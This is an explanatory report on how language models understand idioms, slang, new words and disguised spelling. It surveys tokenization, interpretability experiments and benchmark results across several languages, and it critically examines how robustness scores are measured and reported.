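# How well language models understand idioms, slang and obfuscated phrasing

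## How language models read words, and what makes phrasing unusual

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People use such models to answer questions, translate, summarise and carry out tasks. Most of the text the models learn from is ordinary prose, but people often type idioms, slang, in-jokes, odd spellings and roundabout sentences. Such phrasing tests a model's comprehension, which is its ability to recover the meaning the writer intended, and its robustness, which is its ability to perform nearly as well when the wording changes but the intended meaning does not. A model can be robust without comprehending the text, for example if it misunderstands a question equally badly with and without its vowels.

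Take the message "I'm very tired, so I'm going home early." A person might send any of these instead:

- "I'm running on fumes, so I'm going home early." The phrase is an idiom, a fixed phrase whose usual meaning does not follow from its words.
- "I'm cooked, gonna dip." This is slang, informal vocabulary that belongs to a group, place or period.
- "Doing a Martin tonight." Martin is the friend who is always in bed by nine. This is in-group language, which members of a community understand and outsiders often do not.
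- "1'm v3ry t1r3d, g01ng h0m3 3arly." The spelling is in disguise. Digits replace letters here; other writers use homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a".
- "It would be wrong to say that I have the energy to stay until the end, and my coat is on." Every word is ordinary and the route is roundabout.

Any of the five can be used for obfuscation, which is wording or spelling that hides a text's meaning from some readers, but most people who use them aren't trying to hide their meaning.

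### From letters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and gives the model a number for each, so the model does not receive letters as a person sees them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that using one token per word makes the vocabulary impractically large and leaves any word that never appeared in training without a token. Using single characters instead leaves almost nothing unknown but makes the sequences long. Current models compromise by keeping common words whole and cutting rare ones into pieces.

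The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Suppose the whole training text is "low low lower lowest". The letters "l" and "o" appear side by side four times, so the algorithm can join them first and then join "lo" to "w", which makes "low" a single token. If someone then types "l0w" with a zero, none of the joins applies, and the word is split into three separate characters. The change is trivial to a person, but it gives the model a different sequence of tokens that rarely or never appeared in its training text.

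Correctly spelled words can also be split. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which one vocabulary cuts into "O", "str", "ich" and "es". Tokenizers differ in how finely they split text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation for one of its recent models, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words (about 1.8 tokens per word), against about 750,000 words (about 1.3 tokens per word) for the company's earlier tokenizer. Two models from one company can therefore receive the same sentence in different pieces, and a spelling may cause errors in only one of them.

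### From tokens back to words

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) traced this process for words split into several tokens. In "unhappiness", which can be split into "un", "h" and "appiness", attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network then supplies something close to a stored entry for the whole word.

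Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the two steps more precisely. They artificially split words that a tokenizer keeps whole and compared the model's internal state after the split with its state for the intact word. Then they copied single components from successful splits into failed ones. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, copying the attention output of one early layer closed 53% of the gap when the two words differed in their first piece, but only 1% when they differed in their second. In the second case, copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries information about the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines the pieces. The same division held in all twelve models they tried.

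The process can fail on text that looks harmless. After "ad" plus "vanced", Llama 2-7B predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the last letter had begun a new word ("draft", "diet"). An important limitation is that Busigin and Pinter could only study words that also exist as a single token, which excludes most rare words and names. Kaplan and colleagues studied words that naturally take several tokens, and could not read 22.6% of them from any layer of Llama 2-7B. That may mean the model has no entry for those words, or only that the method failed to detect it.

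Attention also carries information between words. It gives "cooked" a different internal state in "I'm cooked" than in "I cooked rice", which is how a model can separate the senses of a word. To understand an idiom, the model has to do the same for several words at once.

### The training cut-off

A model's training cut-off is the date after which no text entered its training data. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. A word coined after the cut-off can reach the model only through the conversation or a search tool, if it has one.

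A model's official cut-off date is less exact than it looks. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a given source often ends well before that date, partly because web collections contain many old copies of documents. Asking the model for its cut-off doesn't help. In a comparison in *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude 3 Opus gave its cut-off as 2021, while Anthropic's figure was August 2023. There is also little text to learn from when a word spread only a month before the cut-off.

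*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) provides the best measurement of the effect. It dated thousands of new Korean words and sorted them by whether they appeared before or after each model's cut-off. Given only the word, thirteen proprietary models defined on average 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. The models could probably guess some of the later words from their parts. They failed to define most of the earlier words, so a model may not know a word even if it appeared before the cut-off.

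### Three points of failure

To understand a strange message, a reader has to identify the words, know what they can mean, and choose the meaning that fits. A model can go wrong at each step.

A language model may fail to recover a word from an unusual spelling. For example, it may read the pieces of "t1r3d" without forming an internal representation of anything like "tired". This can affect its answer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing the words that three models had rebuilt from single characters reduced their accuracy.

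A language model may recover the words in a phrase and still not know what they mean. "Doing a Martin" is spelled normally, but no amount of training on public text would teach a model its meaning. The same is true of slang that appeared after the model's training cut-off.

A model may instead have learned several meanings of an expression and pick the wrong one. "Cooked", for example, has an old sense and a recent one. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 4,759 new Chinese expressions, includes a phrase for fish farming that people now use for keeping several romantic prospects going at once. Roundabout wording fits this scheme least well because every word in it is familiar. Models mostly get it wrong by misreading the whole sentence, for example by missing a "not", which is closest to choosing the wrong meaning.

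A wrong answer alone does not show which of these happened. A tester can find out by changing one thing at a time, though few published tests do this. If normal spelling fixes the error, the model had trouble reading the words. If supplying a definition fixes it, the model did not know the meaning. If the model can give the right definition when asked but still misreads the sentence, it chose the wrong meaning.

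### Four kinds of test, and what each can miss

Most tests of unusual phrasing take one of four forms.

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to mark, but also the easiest to pass without the knowledge they are meant to test. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives 50%, and 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test where guessing gives 25%. When Kim and colleagues tested models on new words, the models filled a blank correctly from four options 85.9% of the time even for words they could not define. Some of those correct answers came from real inference from the sentence rather than knowledge of the word.

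Asking a model to write a definition gives it no options to choose from, but doesn't always show whether the model can use the concept it defines. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models of that time to define 32 concepts, including rhyme schemes and ideas from game theory. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the same models then had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. The concepts were not slang words, so the rate does not carry over to slang, but a model may likewise define a slang term correctly and be unable to use it. Another language model now usually grades the definitions. The grader in Kim and colleagues' test agreed with a human rater 81% of the time, so small differences between scores in that test deserve little weight.

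In a restoration test, the model must turn obfuscated text back into plain text, such as "t1r3d" into "tired". This comes closest to testing whether the model recovered the words, but answers often have to match an exact string. Zhao and colleagues found that some models explained an expression correctly but, when asked for its source form, wrote a different phrase with the same meaning. Kimi-K2.5 scored 82.61% for definitions and 59.09% for restoration on words whose characters were split into components, though the set held only 23 words, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Restoration can also overstate understanding, because a model may expand an abbreviation correctly without knowing that it is a compliment.

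Testing a model on a task, such as answering a question or translating a message, is closest to what users want, but the results are the hardest to interpret. The model may fail because the task involved hard arithmetic, or succeed because the unusual phrase didn't matter. For example, a model can tell when the speaker of "I'm running on fumes and leaving at nine" is leaving without understanding "running on fumes". Researchers can address this by giving the model the same task in plain wording and comparing the results.

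Two tests of the same words can give very different results. On old Chinese words with new senses, GPT-5.1 wrote a correct definition 54.94% of the time, but 96.46% of the time it identified which of four sentences used the new sense. The other three sentences all used the standard sense, so the model could answer correctly just by spotting the odd one out.

### Measuring a drop

The comparison between plain and altered text yields the figure that most robustness studies report:

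accuracy drop = accuracy on plain text − accuracy on altered text

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in plain wording and 60% after the wording is changed, its accuracy drops by 20 percentage points. The relative drop is those 20 points divided by the starting score of 80, or 25%. A fall from 40% to 20% is also 20 points, but the relative drop is 50%. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns about 25%, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 20 of the 55 points it had above guessing, or about 36%.

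Drops in performance are easy to misreport. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points. It describes this 0.41-point gain as a 17% relative reduction, but dividing by the starting 2.79 gives about 15%. It also matters which drop a study reports. The paper's figure of 6.49 points for the same model under word-level changes is the drop under the worst alteration in the group, averaged over six benchmarks, so a typical typo causes a smaller drop. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a change of wording breaks ten answers and repairs ten others, the drop is zero even though twenty answers have changed.

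Drops in performance are comparable across studies only if the studies changed the text in the same way. These controlled changes are called perturbations, and their names are inconsistent: "typos" may mean swapped letters in one study and missing letters in another. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) tries to standardize the names with a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, grouped by the part of the text they change. The character family includes "leetspeak" (digits for letters), "homoglyph" (look-alike characters) and "disemvowel", which turns "hello" into "hll". The word-level family includes typos, merged words and split words. A paraphrasing family includes "verbose_expansion", which rewrites text in wordier, more roundabout language. Tran marks entries that insert hidden instructions as out of scope because they change the task and belong to prompt injection (untrusted text that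 a model wrongly follows as an instruction). The catalogue covers disguised spelling thoroughly and roundabout wording in part. It has no entry for idioms or in-jokes, and the closest it comes to slang is a rewrite in a casual register. Although rules can produce misspellings, testers mostly have to collect examples of current slang and shared jokes from people.

### Why a human baseline matters

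A drop in accuracy counts against the model only if people can still understand the altered text. Romanou and colleagues checked this with a language model as judge and, for the riskiest changes, three expert annotators. They found that 99.8% of the cases judged kept all the information needed to answer. This shows that the questions remained answerable, but not how many people would have answered them correctly. If human accuracy falls from 95% to 75% on the same text, a model's 20-point drop is due more to the text than to the model.

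Human scores on slang and in-jokes depend on who takes the test, because a member of the community may score near 100% and an outsider near zero. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between their test and the model's. These details would also be useful for tests of slang and in-jokes, along with participants' age and region and whether they could look things up.

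A model that scores as well as people on a test may still not understand the material as well as they do. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and the questions catch those misunderstandings. A model may misunderstand in ways that examiners didn't anticipate.

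## Idioms: choosing between the figurative and the literal meaning

An idiom such as "kick the bucket" has a figurative meaning (to die) and a literal one (to strike a pail with your foot). A model that has learned both can still misread a sentence by choosing the wrong one. Common idioms therefore show how a model chooses between meanings, without the added difficulty of unfamiliar vocabulary. English datasets such as VNC-Tokens (2008) and MAGPIE (2020) have long tested this choice. But most of MAGPIE's literal examples also alter the phrase, as in "he kicked the tin bucket", and *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) points out that a model can spot the alteration and ignore the context.

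### Following "kick the bucket" through a model

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, traced both readings through Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They took 245 English idioms whose literal reading people had rated as plausible and put each into an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word indicates which reading the model is using, since "old" or "sick" fits dying and "angry" or "mad" fits kicking a pail.

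To turn this into a measurement, they needed a list of telltale words for each idiom. They gave a larger model two plain versions of the sentence, one with "die" and one with "kick the container", and compared its predictions for the next word. The 20 words that the first version favoured most became the figurative list, and the 20 that the second favoured most became the literal list. Each reading then has a score between 0 and 1:

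figurative score = total probability of the 20 figurative words

literal score = total probability of the 20 literal words

The experiments change something inside the model and record how far the two scores move. In a knockout, the researchers disable one component, here by replacing its output at the idiom's tokens with its average output over all the idiom sentences, so that it no longer carries anything specific to "kick the bucket". If the figurative score falls, the figurative reading depended on that component. Activation patching copies an internal state from one sentence to another, much as Busigin and Pinter did between split words. If the model's prediction moves towards the sentence that the state came from, that state carries the relevant information.

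The figurative reading depended on the first few layers. Knocking out attention in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Knocking out the early feed-forward networks had a similar effect, but from layer 4 onwards, knockouts at the idiom's tokens changed almost nothing. Attention seems to combine "kick", "the" and "bucket", and the feed-forward networks then convert the result into something like "die", weakening the literal reading. A model rebuilds a single word from its pieces in a similar way.

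To check whether layer 1 matters for every sentence, idiom or not, Oh and colleagues ran the same knockouts on the plain versions. The damage in layer 1 was much smaller, although knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 0 harmed all the sentences. They also copied the output of the early feed-forward networks and of 20 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, from the idiom sentence into the "kick the container" sentence. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, while copying randomly chosen components moved both by less than 0.01. The effects varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58, so copying must have worked strongly for some idioms and had little or the opposite effect for others.

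Both readings are still available when the model predicts the next word. Oh and colleagues found that they reach the end of the sentence by partly separate routes. One runs through the word after the idiom, "because", where the model's internal state leans towards the figurative reading from the middle layers on. Replacing that state with the one from the "kick the container" sentence raised the literal score by up to 0.13 and lowered the figurative score by up to 0.10. The other route runs directly from the idiom to the final word. To isolate it, they replaced the internal state at the idiom and restored the original at "because". Removing the literal reading from this direct route lowered the literal score by up to 0.25, but removing the figurative reading lowered the figurative score by only 0.10, so the direct route mostly carries the literal meaning.

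In a second set of experiments, the idiom followed a sentence that suggested a literal kick, such as "The vending machine ate his coins." Knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by 0.33, so the model had begun to retrieve "die" even though the context favored the literal meaning. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then brought in the surrounding words and corrected the reading. Knocking out that attention brought the figurative score back up.

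The model therefore seems to need an extra step to interpret an idiom literally, because it has to override the conventional meaning it has already retrieved. If so, it should misinterpret literal uses more often than figurative ones. This prediction is an inference from how a small model succeeds. The experiment doesn't show it directly, because it kept only idioms for which the context had moved the model in the right direction.

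How far this applies to other models is less certain. Oh and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and in two Qwen2.5 models, the smaller of which has half a billion parameters. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, reached a similar result by another method in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. He compared the model's internal state after "That was a piece of cake" with its state after "That was easy". By layer 4 the similarity was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.45 for near-copies such as "a slice of cake", and information had moved between the words in layers 0 to 2. Gomes also found attention heads that were active for several idioms, but the model used them differently for each idiom, and there was no general signal marking a phrase as an idiom.

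Early retrieval thus holds in three families of small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, which is decent evidence for models of that size. Current commercial models are probably far larger, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them revise their interpretation in a way these experiments didn't allow. A knockout also puts a model into states that don't occur in normal use, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

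### Remembering an idiom and knowing what it means

If a model retrieves the figurative meaning so early, it may just be recalling a memorised meaning. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Memorization or Reasoning?* with 64,660 idioms in six languages. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word, for example "lining" after "every cloud has a silver". In a separate test, the model had to pick the idiom's meaning from five options, and an answer counted only if it was right in three different orderings of the options. In English, GPT-4o (2024) chose correctly for 96.44% of the idioms it had memorised and 90.42% of those it hadn't. In Korean, the figures were 83.31% and 72.91%.

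Memorisation clearly helps, but it doesn't explain a score of 90% on "unmemorised" idioms. Some idioms, such as "silver lining", are easy to work out from their words. The completion test is also strict about wording, and a model can know what a phrase means without being able to recite it. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between recitation and understanding in Arabic. On average, 22 models completed 10.65% of Arabic proverbs but picked the right explanation from two choices 86.57% of the time. Guessing alone would score 50%, but the other 36.57 points are still far more than the completion score would suggest.

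### A test of literal and figurative use in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIDI, a dataset that, unlike those two tests, checks whether a model notices when a familiar idiom is used literally. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Each idiom appears figuratively in a sentence and in a short dialogue, and also literally in another sentence and dialogue if a literal use makes sense, which gives 8,378 contexts in all. The model reads one context and chooses what the idiom means there from four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning, a wrong figurative meaning and a wrong literal meaning. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

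The researchers grouped the languages by how much digital text and institutional support they have. The high-resource group is Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The medium-resource group is Indonesian, Vietnamese and the Arabic of the United Arab Emirates. The other twelve, which include Yoruba, Tamil and Egyptian Arabic, are low-resource. The two strongest models in the test, both from 2025, scored as follows:

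| Languages | GPT-5.2, figurative | GPT-5.2, literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource | 97.0% | 35.2% | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource | 97.2% | 76.8% | 99.2% | 72.1% |
| Low-resource | 86.7% | 58.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% |

The scores for literal use in high-resource languages are surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 found the literal meaning only about a third of the time. A model that ignored the context and always gave the figurative meaning would score close to 100% on figurative uses and 0% on literal ones, and GPT-5.2's results are closer to that than to those of a reader who follows the context.

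GPT-5.2 gave the figurative meaning of idioms where the context called for the literal one. A lack of knowledge can't explain these errors, because when the researchers removed the context and asked only for the figurative meaning, the model was right 97.8% of the time in the high-resource languages.

Some errors in low-resource languages do come from missing knowledge. GPT-5.2 recalled 84.0% of the figurative meanings in these languages without context. When the prompt included both a context and the English meaning, it chose the right figurative answer 95.6% of the time. Almheiri and colleagues describe the second task as a test of reasoning, but it mostly requires the model to match an English definition to the same definition in another language. The result shows that a definition makes up for the missing knowledge, but it shows little about how well the model reasons.

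The researchers also tested which meaning each model preferred by default, giving it no context and only the two correct meanings to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 89.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 77.4% of the time. Mixtral 8×7B, an older open model, chose each meaning about half the time. It also had the best literal score in the high-resource languages, 67.0%, although its figurative score was only 79.4%. These results fit the idea that a model has to override an idiom's conventional meaning to read it literally, and that a stronger default is harder to override.

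The comparison with open models needs caution because the paper reports two very different scores for Llama 3.1 8B on what should be the same task, single sentences in medium-resource languages. The model scored 27.6% in the main results, but its starting score in a later experiment was 78.6%. A gap that large probably comes from a difference in prompting or marking, and it makes any trend across the weaker models hard to trust.

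### Is the question to blame?

The question "What does the phrase mean?" can be read as asking for the phrase's general meaning, as when a language learner asks about a dictionary entry. A model could therefore understand that "She kicked the bucket across the yard" describes kicking a real bucket and still choose the conventional meaning. A sensible reply might be that the phrase means "to die" but that she really did kick a bucket, and the four options don't allow that answer.

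People also do worse on literal uses of idioms than on figurative ones, but their drop is much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Almheiri and colleagues gave native speakers the same multiple-choice questions for a random 10% of the idioms in nine of the languages. People scored 97% on figurative uses and 89% on literal ones, while Gemini scored 95% and 59% on the same questions. The gap between people and Gemini on literal uses was largest in Russian, where people scored 98% and Gemini scored 30%.

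People can answer these questions, so ambiguity alone can't explain the models' errors. I would put less weight on the exact size of the gap.

The sample has about ten idioms per language for most of the nine languages, and it leaves out Chinese, which supplies nearly half of the high-resource contexts. The breakdown by figurative and literal use covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro and one open model, so there is no exactly matching human score for GPT-5.2's 35.2%. The human score also doesn't establish how the models interpreted the question, because people and models may respond differently to the same wording. A question about the event itself, such as "Is she alive?", would help show whether a model had misread the sentence or the original question.

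English is not among the 18 languages, and the best comparable English test gives a different result. Mi and colleagues built DICE, a set of 2,066 sentences containing 402 English idioms, each in the same form in its literal and figurative uses. They asked models directly whether each use was literal or figurative. GPT-4o got every literal sentence right for 71.1% of the idioms and every figurative sentence right for 69.5%, so it showed no lean towards the figurative reading. The older Llama 2 70B leaned heavily towards it, with 24.5% for literal sentences and 93.2% for figurative ones.

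DICE differs from MIDI in its language, its models and its question, so the comparison can't show which of these removed the lean. The question is a likely cause, because it tells the model that a literal reading is possible. The sentences may also have contributed, because a model could have used length or style to tell the literal ones from the figurative ones. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, which average 15.4 words, while the figurative ones came from existing collections and average 28.1.

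GPT-4o got every sentence right, literal and figurative, for only 48.59% of the idioms. Its overall accuracy was 84.33%, and each idiom has about five sentences. A model with that accuracy whose errors fell at random would get all five right about 43% of the time. The 48.59% is therefore roughly what an ordinary error rate produces and doesn't point to a special weakness, although Mi and colleagues take it as evidence that models make poor use of context.

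*IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026) tested small models trained to separate idiomatic from literal uses in English, rather than chat models. Its dataset contains more than 190,000 examples of over 12,000 idioms, many of them written by GPT-4-class models. The best classifier, a version of the 2019 model RoBERTa, was 92.6% accurate. A much simpler program that only weighs which words occur, ignoring their order, reached 86.5%. Most of the examples must therefore be identifiable from their vocabulary, such as "illness" near "kicked the bucket", or from the habits of the model that wrote them.

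The remaining errors again tend toward the idiomatic reading. RoBERTa classed "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as idiomatic, although the man literally kicks a bucket. Some of its other supposed errors look like mistakes in the dataset. In one of the most confident, it classed "she opened the world like an oyster" as idiomatic, while the dataset labels it literal.

Sharara and Abi Akl also tested systems on search tasks. Given an Arabic sentence, their best system ranked the right English idiom first 57.8% of the time, up from 19.1% before special training. Given an idiom, another system ranked the right meaning first 67.4% of the time. These scores probably understate what the systems can do, because near misses count as errors, such as returning "reveal confidential information" when the expected meaning was "reveal gossip".

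### Why medium-resource languages scored highest

Surprisingly, models did best on the medium-resource languages in MIDI. On single sentences, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% in these languages, against 65.1% in high-resource languages and 68.5% in low-resource ones. This is partly because models do worse on literal uses, which make up a third of the medium-resource contexts and half of the high-resource ones. The medium-resource share is lower because the Vietnamese idioms have no literal uses and only about half of the Indonesian ones do.

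GPT-5.2 scored about 24 points higher in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and the mix of literal and figurative uses explains only three or four of those points. If the two kinds of use counted equally in both groups, the scores would be 87.0% and 66.1%. Most of the lead comes from the literal uses, where GPT-5.2 scored 76.8% in medium-resource languages and 35.2% in high-resource ones. The medium-resource figure for literal uses covers only Indonesian and Emirati Arabic. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that training text in medium-resource languages may be cleaner, but they didn't test this. The literal uses in Indonesian and Emirati Arabic may also be easier to recognise.

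### What conversation and steering add

Models generally did better when the idiom came at the end of a short dialogue than when it appeared in a single sentence. GPT-5.2's score rose from 68.5% to 77.1% in low-resource languages and from 65.1% to 67.1% in high-resource ones. A dialogue offers more clues about what the speaker means. However, the team wrote the answer options for the dialogues and reused them for the sentences, where they sometimes fit less well, especially in Japanese. The Japanese speakers who took the test scored 100% on dialogues and 78% on sentences. Some of the models' improvement therefore probably comes from better-fitting options.

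Almheiri and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state while it works on an answer. They averaged the model's states on prompts that call for reasoning and subtracted its average state on prompts that call for recall. Adding the difference should push the model towards reasoning, and subtracting it should do the opposite. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B, accuracy rose by an average of 0.36 to 0.78 points, whether the difference was added or subtracted.

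The researchers conclude that recall and reasoning support each other: recall supplies the candidate meanings and reasoning picks one. This is plausible, but these gains are weak evidence for it because the team tried at least 15 layers in each model and reported the best one for each language and task. Choosing the best layer tends to produce small gains whichever way the push goes. The worst layer lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average.

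### Understanding an idiom and using it

Attia and colleagues found that language models were better at choosing an idiom's meaning than at choosing when to use it. They tested 22 models on 150 Egyptian Arabic idioms. In the understanding task, a model chose between two explanations of an idiom. In the use task, it read a sentence and chose which of two idioms belonged in it. The models averaged 78.52% on understanding and 64.45% on use. Random guessing would score 50% on both tasks, so the models' margin over guessing was about half as large on use as on understanding.

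Strong models also scored lower on the use task than on the understanding task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) had the best score for use, 85.33%, but scored 95.33% for understanding. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.67% for understanding and 63.33% for use. The idioms that most models got wrong also differed between the tasks, which suggests that the use task was not just a harder version of the same test.

Some of the 14-point drop could come from how the wrong answers were produced, though. For the understanding task, GPT-4.1 wrote false explanations without seeing the idiom. For the use task, a native speaker picked a real idiom that was plausible but wrong, which may well be harder to reject. The drop is in the same direction as the result from Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models could usually define concepts but often failed to apply them.

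When the understanding task included a sentence containing the idiom, the average rose to 89.18%. Context helped because every sentence used the idiom figuratively. In MIDI, the context sometimes indicated a meaning other than the conventional one, and the models often failed to choose that meaning.

Recognising a correct explanation of an idiom is clearly easier for the models than writing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of Egyptian idioms scored an average of 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, the highest of any model. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations, and people who marked a sample from all the models gave slightly lower scores. The explanations covered a larger set that included less familiar idioms, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the understanding scores.

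Models may have difficulty using idioms partly because they misjudge tone. A model could explain an insult correctly and still use it as a compliment. Attia and colleagues asked models whether each idiom was positive, negative or neutral, and counted only the 104 idioms on which three Egyptian speakers agreed. The best model matched the speakers 85.58% of the time. The models' average accuracy rose by 22.11 points when they saw a plain explanation in place of the idiom, so they often missed a tone in the idiom that they could judge from its explanation.

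## Slang and new words: what the model has learned and what it can infer

Common idioms usually appear many times in a large model's training text. Slang changes faster, so a new expression may appear rarely or not at all before the training cut-off. Sometimes the word itself is missing from the text, and sometimes an old word has gained a new sense, as when "salty" means resentful. A model can also get the meaning right but the tone wrong, because "let him cook" is encouragement from one speaker and mockery from another. A dictionary entry would solve the problem of a missing word, but it would help less with "let him cook", because a good entry would list both uses and leave the reader to choose.

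### What one sentence can supply

Suppose a friend writes, "My landlord kept the deposit and I crashed out." In recent slang, "crash out" means to lose control of your temper or emotions, but an older meaning is to fall asleep. A reader who knows only the older meaning can see that sleep is an odd response to losing a deposit and guess that the friend reacted badly. The reader can't tell from the sentence whether the friend cried, shouted or broke something, or whether people say "crash out" jokingly about small annoyances.

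Other sentences don't show which meaning the writer intended. "Sorry I missed your call, I crashed out last night" fits both. A model that has learned only the older meaning will probably choose it, and nothing in the sentence will indicate a mistake. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), a study of AI help with new expressions across cultures, includes an AI-written explanation of "crash out" as suddenly falling asleep from exhaustion. The explanation is fluent and describes a real use of the phrase, so a reader who needed the help would struggle to notice the problem.

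### Words the model has not learned

The Korean test KoAGE also measures how much one example sentence helps models define new words. When Kim and colleagues added a sentence in which somebody had used the word, the proprietary models' average rate of correct definitions rose from 34.7% to 51.7% for words that appeared before the models' cut-offs, and from 11.1% to 31.2% for later words. Partly correct definitions counted as wrong.

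Three of the stronger or more recent models scored as follows:

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier words, alone | Earlier words, with a sentence | Later words, alone | Later words, with a sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 57.5% | 70.0% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 40.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 64.9% | 71.9% | 25.8% | 51.8% |

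The scores for later words don't rank the models fairly, because each model has its own cut-off and therefore its own set of later words. Some of these sets are probably small. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores for later words could come from as few as 41 words, with 8 defined correctly at first and 17 after the model saw a sentence.

The gap between earlier and later words stayed at about 20 points even after the models read each word in a sentence, so the sentences did not supply everything the models needed. Some of that gap must come from words the models already knew. But among the words they had failed to define on their own, they correctly defined 39.8% of the earlier ones and 25.8% of the later ones when given a sentence. One explanation is that the models had seen some of the earlier words in training and remembered too little to define them unaided, but enough for a sentence to remind them.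 The later words may also just be harder.

How a word is built affects how much of its meaning a model can guess without context. One Korean expression for economically inactive young people joins a form of the verb "to rest" to the word for "youth", so a reader can infer most of the meaning from the parts. The Korean word for a sudden awkward silence keeps one syllable from each of three words, so a reader first has to work out the missing syllables. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 396 blends and abbreviations, such as "danmato", from the Korean words for "sweet" and "tomato".

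Lee and colleagues' full collection has 1,785 new words that appeared in Korean news from 2020 onwards. On most of its tasks, nine models averaged roughly 30 to 50 out of 100, even though most of the models were released after most of the words appeared. The researchers suggest that the words are too rare for the models to have learned them well. The collection also leaves out expressions confined to one group, so its words should be more likely to appear in training data than the slang of a small online community.

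### Building a definition from people's posts

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, tested whether models could learn Chinese buzzwords from repeated examples, the way a person can after seeing an unfamiliar word several times online. They collected 1,127 expressions and an average of 31 social media posts for each, and removed posts that explained the meaning. One expression translates as "gutlessness fee", which people use to complain about being poorly paid for their efforts.

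Their method, RESS, has the model write several definitions from the same posts and then combine them. Each draft comes from a different angle, which the researchers took from work on how children learn words:

- what the speaker is trying to do by using the word
- which other concepts the word goes with
- what grammatical job it does
- what the post reveals about the social situation, such as the speaker's tone
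- what the surrounding text says
- what the word's sound and spelling suggest

The phrase "0 frame startup" began as a term for a video game move that takes effect the instant a player presses the button. One post in the collection describes a colleague who "0 frame startups" into singing whenever the writer plays music. The draft about intention might describe the writer as teasing the colleague, the draft about concepts might connect the phrase to games and speed, and the draft about surrounding text might mention that the singing follows the music at once. A final prompt then merges the drafts into something like "to act immediately, without preparation".

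GPT-4o graded the definitions for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Its own definitions scored 2.05 when it was given only the word, 2.50 with the posts and a simple prompt, 2.95 with FOCUS, the best existing method, and 3.04 with RESS. The posts helped a good deal and a better prompt helped further, but RESS scored only 0.09 points higher than FOCUS. Two people who compared definitions of 100 buzzwords also preferred those from RESS.

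The paper overstates one of the gains. It reports that RESS made definitions 3.31% more complete on average across four models, but completeness fell by 3.44% for one of them. The average is 3.31% only if that loss is counted as a gain. With the loss subtracted from the other models' gains, the average is about 1.6%.

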